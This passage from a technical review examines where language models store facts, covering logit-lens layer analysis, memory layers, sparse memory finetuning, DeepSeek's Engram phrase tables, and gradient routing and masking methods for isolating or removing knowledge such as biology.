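Training on nothing but random strings also seems to have damaged Llama's ability to learn, and mixing in random words prevented this. After learning the random pairs without mixing, Llama learned only 5.4% of the training examples in one set of programming problems, compared with 98.1% when random words were mixed into stage 1. However, random words also helped with PopQA and TriviaQA, where the model learned the stage 2 data well without them.

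### Do the facts move to earlier layers?

To see where the facts were, Chen and colleagues applied the logit lens to 100 examples from each set and recorded the first layer at which the correct token entered the top ten. They compared models trained without mixing and models trained with random words in stage 1 and general text in stage 2:

| Facts | Mean first layer, no mixing | Mean first layer, REMIX | Standard deviation, no mixing | Standard deviation, REMIX | Accuracy, no mixing | Accuracy, REMIX |
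| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random pairs | 26.8 | 25.9 | 15.9 | 21.6 | 40.6% | 80.0% |
| PopQA | 23.5 | 22.1 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 73.0% | 91.0% |
| TriviaQA | 24.2 | 22.6 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 68.0% | 92.0% |

They conclude that REMIX stores facts in earlier layers and spreads them over more layers.

The shift is small, between 0.9 and 1.6 layers in a 32-layer model. If the 100 examples are independent, the shifts for PopQA and TriviaQA are about twice their standard errors, so chance probably doesn't explain them, though it could. The answers still appear in the last third of the network in both versions.

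The evidence for a wider spread is weaker. The standard deviation hardly changes for PopQA or TriviaQA, and the values for the random pairs can't be standard deviations of layer numbers. For numbers between 1 and 32 with a mean of 26.8, the largest possible standard deviation is 11.6:

√((32 − 26.8) × (26.8 − 1)) ≈ 11.6

For a mean of 25.9, the limit is 12.3. The paper says it normalises the measure by the total number of occurrences, but this doesn't explain what 15.9 and 21.6 represent. They could be variances entered in the wrong column. Their square roots, 4.0 and 4.6, would be in line with the other two sets, and the spread would then increase by less than one layer.

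The means are also hard to interpret because the two versions differ so much in accuracy. The paper doesn't explain how it counts answers whose correct token never enters the top ten. If every wrong answer counts as layer 32, as in Gao's measure, then the 73 correct answers out of 100 on PopQA without mixing would need to average 20.4 to give the reported mean. With REMIX, the 91 correct answers would average 21.1. The facts that the model recalls would therefore appear slightly later with REMIX, even though its overall mean is earlier, and the same would be true for the other two sets. If the means instead leave out answers whose correct token never enters the top ten, they compare different groups of facts.

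The answer could also appear at an earlier layer because the model recalls it better. A model that associates a question more strongly with its answer may score the answer higher at every layer, so the answer reaches the top ten at an earlier layer even if the same layers store the fact. This would also explain why Chen and colleagues found no shift in the version trained with general text in stage 1 only, which forgot the random pairs. They take this result as evidence that storing facts in earlier layers protects them, but both explanations predict it.

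The logit lens shows the layer at which an answer becomes readable, and Chen and colleagues didn't intervene on any layer. Resetting the upper layers to their pretrained weights, as Zhang, Li and Wu did with the invented countries, would test whether the REMIX model depends less on those layers for its facts. It would also help to apply the logit lens to the version with general text in stage 2 alone, which protected PopQA and TriviaQA slightly better after training on more facts than mixing in both stages did. If that version showed no shift, facts wouldn't need to move to earlier layers to be protected.

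## Training facts into designated parameters

In most of the experiments so far, training determined which weights held a fact, and researchers had to find them afterwards. Researchers can also choose the weights in advance. Boglioni and colleagues did this with invented personal details so that they could test unlearning methods knowing which weights held them. Others do it to add facts without damaging old ones, or to delete unwanted knowledge by switching off the part of the model that holds it. Some give the model a separate table for facts, while others reserve part of an ordinary transformer and control which training examples can change it.

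### Memory layers

A memory layer replaces a feed-forward layer with a very large table of trainable keys and values. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, describe the basic version in three steps. The layer turns the input into a query vector q, then computes:

I = the positions of the k keys that match q best

s = softmax(K_I·q)

y = s·V_I

The output y is a weighted mixture of k values. This resembles the key-value account of ordinary feed-forward layers, but each input uses a far smaller share of the pairs. A memory layer may use 32 entries out of a million, so training on one text leaves almost all of the table unchanged.

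Comparing the query with a million keys would be slow, so Berges and colleagues use a shortcut from *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019). They split the query into two halves and compare each half with its own set of 1,024 half-keys. Any half-key from one set can combine with any from the other, so 2,048 half-keys give 1,048,576 full keys.

They added such tables to a model with 1.3 billion parameters and trained it on 1 trillion tokens:

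| Model | Total parameters | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA | PIQA (physical common sense) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 | 72.7 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 | 73.7 |
| 1 million entries | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 | 75.4 |
| 64 million entries | 139 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 | 77.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, no memory | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 | 78.4 |

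The largest gains came on the two factual question-answering tests. With 64 million entries, the model came close to Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, although Llama was trained with ten times as much computation.

This suggests that the table stores facts but doesn't test that directly. Berges and colleagues didn't switch the table off or trace a fact to its entries, and they describe their evidence on factuality as only "high level". The ordinary layers could instead have learned more facts because the table took over some of their other processing.

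In these models, three layers share one table. Any of the three can look up a fact in the table, so the fact doesn't belong to a single layer. Replacing six feed-forward layers instead of three made the results worse, so the table can't do everything that feed-forward layers do.

### Updating only the entries specific to a new fact

In the two-fact example, learning one fact damaged another because their keys overlapped. If two facts use different entries of a table, training on one should leave the other intact. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a million-entry table at layer 12 of 22.

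Training every entry that a new fact uses still caused forgetting, probably because some of those entries also help with grammar and other general tasks. Lin and colleagues therefore score each entry by how specific it is to the current batch of training text:

score(i) = (c(i) / Σ c(j)) · log((|B| + 1) / (b(i) + 1))

Here c(i) is the number of times the batch uses entry i, |B| is the number of background batches of general text (1,000), and b(i) is the number of those batches that use entry i. Search engines use a similar score, TF-IDF, to find the words that distinguish a document.

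Suppose entry A accounts for 2% of the lookups in a batch and occurs in 9 of the 1,000 background batches, while entry B accounts for 10% of the lookups but occurs in 900 background batches. A scores 0.092 and B scores 0.011, so the method ranks A above B for training even though the batch uses B five times as often. It updates only the values of the top-scoring entries and freezes the rest of the model.

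Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 TriviaQA facts one at a time, using several paraphrases of each. Full fine-tuning cut the model's NaturalQuestions score by 89% and LoRA cut it by 71%. Updating only 500 selected entries per batch cut it by 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well as with the other two methods.

The choice of optimiser accounts for part of the gap. Each method used the optimiser that suited it best, with plain gradient descent (SGD) for the sparse updates and AdamW for the other two. In separate runs with SGD, the LoRA model that learned the most saw its NaturalQuestions score fall 36%, from about 0.14 to 0.09. But it scored only 0.58 on the new facts, compared with more than 0.7 for the sparse method. Lin and colleagues also report that sparse updates caused less forgetting than the other two methods when all three used AdamW.

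All weights outside the selected entries stayed frozen, so whatever the model learned must depend on changes to those entries. To estimate how widely a fact spreads, Lin and colleagues counted the entries that every paraphrase of the fact shared with the question about it, typically 100 to 500. Updating a small part of these could be enough. For a question about a cat in the television series *Rising Damp*, 169 entries were shared, and training 25 entries was enough for the model to answer correctly.

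Training could not change the frozen weights, but a changed entry can still affect other text that uses it. This problem may grow with the number of facts. At 500 entries per fact, 1,000 facts could take up almost half of the table without sharing any entries, so a much longer series would have to reuse some.

Unlike REMIX, the method adds no unrelated text to later training and needs only stored counts from the background text, but it requires a model with memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds these layers to pretrained models and again finds little forgetting with sparse updates. Full fine-tuning severely reduced those models' performance on a maths test.

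### Engram and the work of early layers

In a memory layer, training determines which entries a text uses. In DeepSeek's Engram, described in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the most recent tokens determine this directly. At each position, the model looks up two phrases in its tables, one made of the last two tokens and one of the last three.

At "France" in "The capital of France is", the phrases are "of France" and "capital of France". A fixed formula, called a hash, turns each phrase into row numbers. Different phrases can land on the same row, so Engram uses eight hashes for each phrase length and joins the results into one vector e. Leaving out a small extra step, it then updates the residual stream h as follows:

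h_new = h + α·W_V·e

The gate α is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the stored vector fits the context. It tended to open at the ends of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

The rows for "capital of France" could in principle store "Paris" directly, because the phrase contains both the relation and the subject. "France has its capital in" does not contain that phrase, so a single fact may need several entries, one for each common wording.

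Cheng and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with Engram at layers 2 and 15 of 30. They removed some of the model's experts to make room for Engram's table, so the model had the same total size as a mixture-of-experts model without Engram. Both models used the same computation per token and the same training text.

| Test | Without Engram | With Engram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
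| PopQA (facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |

Adding the table did little harm to general performance here. Scores rose on every benchmark in Cheng and colleagues' main comparison. After further training on long texts, the Engram model also did better on all but one of the long-text tests, and on that one it scored 99.3 compared with the baseline's 100.0. Smaller models performed best when the table took 20% to 25% of the parameters that each token leaves unused, and giving the table most of those parameters made the models worse.

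The Engram lookup table helped more with reasoning than with recalling facts. Cheng and colleagues think this is because it leaves the early layers less to do. An ordinary model can need about six layers to recognize "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one person, while a lookup can supply much of this at once. Two measurements support this explanation. Under the logit lens, the early layers' predictions were closer to the model's final output with Engram than without it. The representations at layer 5 of the model with Engram were also most similar to those at about layer 12 of the model without it.

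The similarity measurement covered only the last tokens of names, where the table should help most. It shows that the model identifies names several layers earlier, but not that all its processing happens seven layers earlier.

### Does the Engram table hold the facts?

Cheng and colleagues switched the table off after training to find out what it contributed. The model kept 29% to 44% of its performance on factual tests, compared with 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the text supplies the answer. They conclude that the model stores its factual knowledge mainly in the table.

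The reading results make it unlikely that switching off the table simply broke the model. But the paper's account of the early layers suggests that the table may mainly identify names. Removing it would then stop later layers from recalling facts that those layers store themselves. Reading comprehension would suffer less because it depends less on knowing who someone is. To test whether the table stores the facts or mainly helps later layers recall them, researchers could switch it off and then, a few layers later, restore the vector at the subject's last token from a normal run. The test wouldn't be conclusive, since the restored vector could already include facts from the table.

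The rest of the model came to depend on the table, whatever it holds. 29% of the normal TriviaQA score would be about 15, far below the 48.8 of the model trained without a table.

*Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026) provides some evidence that a table's contents are useful outside the model they were trained with. A 0.7-billion-parameter model could benefit from a table trained with another model. A version that looked up only single tokens did not benefit, so the useful content seems to be tied to phrases.

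In a more precise test, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, changed facts in a model with a similar phrase table by updating only the table. After 2,000 edits, the model gave the new answer on 99.5% of the edited prompts and 97.0% of new paraphrases. Switching off the updates for one fact almost eliminated that edit, while switching off the same number of unrelated updates made no difference.

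This locates the edit very well but, as with ROME, not the fact that pretraining stored.

Using phrases as addresses also leads to errors. About 2% of the paraphrases reached none of the entries that Cai and colleagues had updated for the fact, and these accounted for half of the failures on paraphrases. More than 92% of new errors on unrelated questions involved an updated entry. The total damage was small, however. Accuracy on similar but unrelated facts fell from 86.8% to 85.2%, and the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks after 5,000 edits.

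Cai and colleagues note that newer models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also use phrase tables. However, a model given a table may not use it. In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) trained a 10-billion-parameter model with another 1.77 billion parameters in a phrase table. The gates closed during training, and deleting the whole table changed the loss by less than 0.001. Vollmer also found that the training program had used the wrong optimiser throughout, so the result may reflect a problem with that run more than a weakness of phrase tables.

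### Gradient routing

An ordinary transformer has no separate table, but developers can still control which weights learn from which text. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by blocking part of the training signal. For a layer's output a and a mask m of zeros and ones, they replace a with

m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

The function stop leaves the number unchanged but blocks its gradient. The model therefore computes the same answer as before, but training can adjust only the unblocked parts. To remove the knowledge later, developers set those parts to zero.

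When labels are incomplete, gradient routing has an advantage over simply deleting the unwanted text before training, because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once labelled examples have built useful features in the chosen region, those features also help to predict similar unlabelled text. The model then makes fewer errors on that text, which reduces the pressure to learn the same features elsewhere.

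In one experiment on a model with 303 million parameters, researchers sent the training signal for "California" to a single number in the residual stream. That number also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had never sent the signal for those words to it.

They then tried to isolate virology in a 0.7-billion-parameter model by routing 20 words, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 feed-forward neurons in each of the first eight layers. The table shows how much higher the loss was after they removed the neurons, and after they then repaired the model with 32 training steps on general text and up to 20 steps on two biology passages.

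| Text | Rise after removal | Rise after repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology relevant to weapons | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| General web text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

The neurons clearly held more than virology, since removing them initially damaged general text even more. After the repair, the loss on biology remained higher. Excluding the 20 routed words hardly changed this (0.171), so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words. But the repair also reversed almost nine-tenths of the initial rise in biology loss. The experiment can't show how much biology was in the other weights all along and how much the model relearned or recovered during the repair.

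In smaller tests on children's stories, gradient routing removed a topic more thoroughly than filtering whenever some of the stories lacked labels. The model's performance on other stories fell in proportion to the amount of text routed.

### Memorization Sinks

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tried to confine repeated texts to reserved neurons by masking gradients, and found two problems with dividing a model this strictly. The model became worse at predicting new text even before they removed any neurons, because its general neurons could no longer learn from the repeated texts. Removing the reserved neurons did further damage, which was greater the longer the model had trained. The two groups of neurons had learned from different text, but they had been active together and had come to depend on each other.

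Their alternative trains a shared group of neurons on all text. In the main tests, this group makes up 70% of each feed-forward layer, and the sinks make up the other 30%. Each text has an identification number that determines which sinks are active, so the same subset is active every time the model trains on that text and the others are off. After training, the researchers switch off all the sinks.

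The method uses interference between texts. Between two appearances of a text, training on other texts partly overwrites what the shared neurons memorised about it. The text's own sinks are active less often, so less of what they memorised is overwritten. Over many repetitions, the sinks should end up with most of the exact wording, while the shared neurons keep patterns that occur in many texts. Because each sink is often switched off, the rest of the model also learns not to depend on it.

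To test this, Ghosal and colleagues repeated 100 children's stories 128 times. An ordinary model memorised them almost perfectly. In the model with sinks, switching the sinks off raised the loss on these stories to only about two-thirds of the level in a model that hadn't memorised them, so a substantial part of the memorised information was in the shared neurons. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap between repeated and new text.

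The method reduced general ability only slightly in the larger models, whose loss on new text was close to that of ordinary training, but more in the smaller ones. It also depends on recognising when a text is repeated. It worked when 10% of the repeated texts received the wrong number, but much less well at 50%.

Sinks isolate the wording of a text, but not necessarily the facts in it. If 100 different articles state that Paris is the capital of France, each article activates different sinks, so the fact they share should end up in the shared neurons. Ghosal and colleagues suggest giving all texts on one topic the same number, which might isolate facts about the topic, but they didn't test this.

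### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, return to gradient routing and deal with the problem of mutual dependence in another way. They reserve a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer, then treat the training text according to its label:

- Text on the unwanted topic updates only the reserved weights.
- Text that is definitely on other topics passes through the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so the remaining weights learn to work without them.
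- Unlabelled text trains the whole model normally.

They also block updates to the weights directly, whereas Cloud and colleagues blocked signals passing through the network. Blocking those signals distorts the updates to other weights and lets some of the unwanted text change weights outside the reserved region.

Shilov and colleagues measured the leakage in a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. In one run, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage stayed below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. It was lower in larger models, but this model was the largest they tested.

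They then tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. For comparison, they trained one model without biology articles and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. The table gives the results as lost computation, so a value of 38% means that ordinary training could reach the same loss with 38% less computation.

| Knowledge | Gradient masking | Without biology articles | Without biology and related articles |
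| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Related fields | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

Gradient masking removed the most biology knowledge and preserved more knowledge of related fields than the stricter filter did. Filtering improved general knowledge because the computation it saved was used to train the models on other articles.

The removal was also hard to reverse. The model needed 350 steps of further training to regain its biology knowledge, the same number as a model trained with strict filtering. A model that had unlearned biology after ordinary training needed 50.

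However, this isn't good evidence that the reserved weights had stored the biology. Even before Shilov and colleagues removed those weights, the model was so poor at biology that ordinary training could have matched it with 85% less computation. The method had mostly stopped the model from learning biology, which would explain why it recovered as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

A looser version comes closer to storing knowledge in a chosen place. It reserved more neurons and let biology articles also update the embeddings and some of the other feed-forward weights. The loss in biology was 30% before the reserved weights were removed and 88% afterwards. Because this change is much larger, far more of the knowledge must have depended on those weights, but more also remained without them.

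It is also uncertain whether developers need gradient masking for poorly labelled data. *DETER* (2026) cites Rathi and Radford (2026), who found that filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents also works with noisy labels if pretraining uses enough computation.
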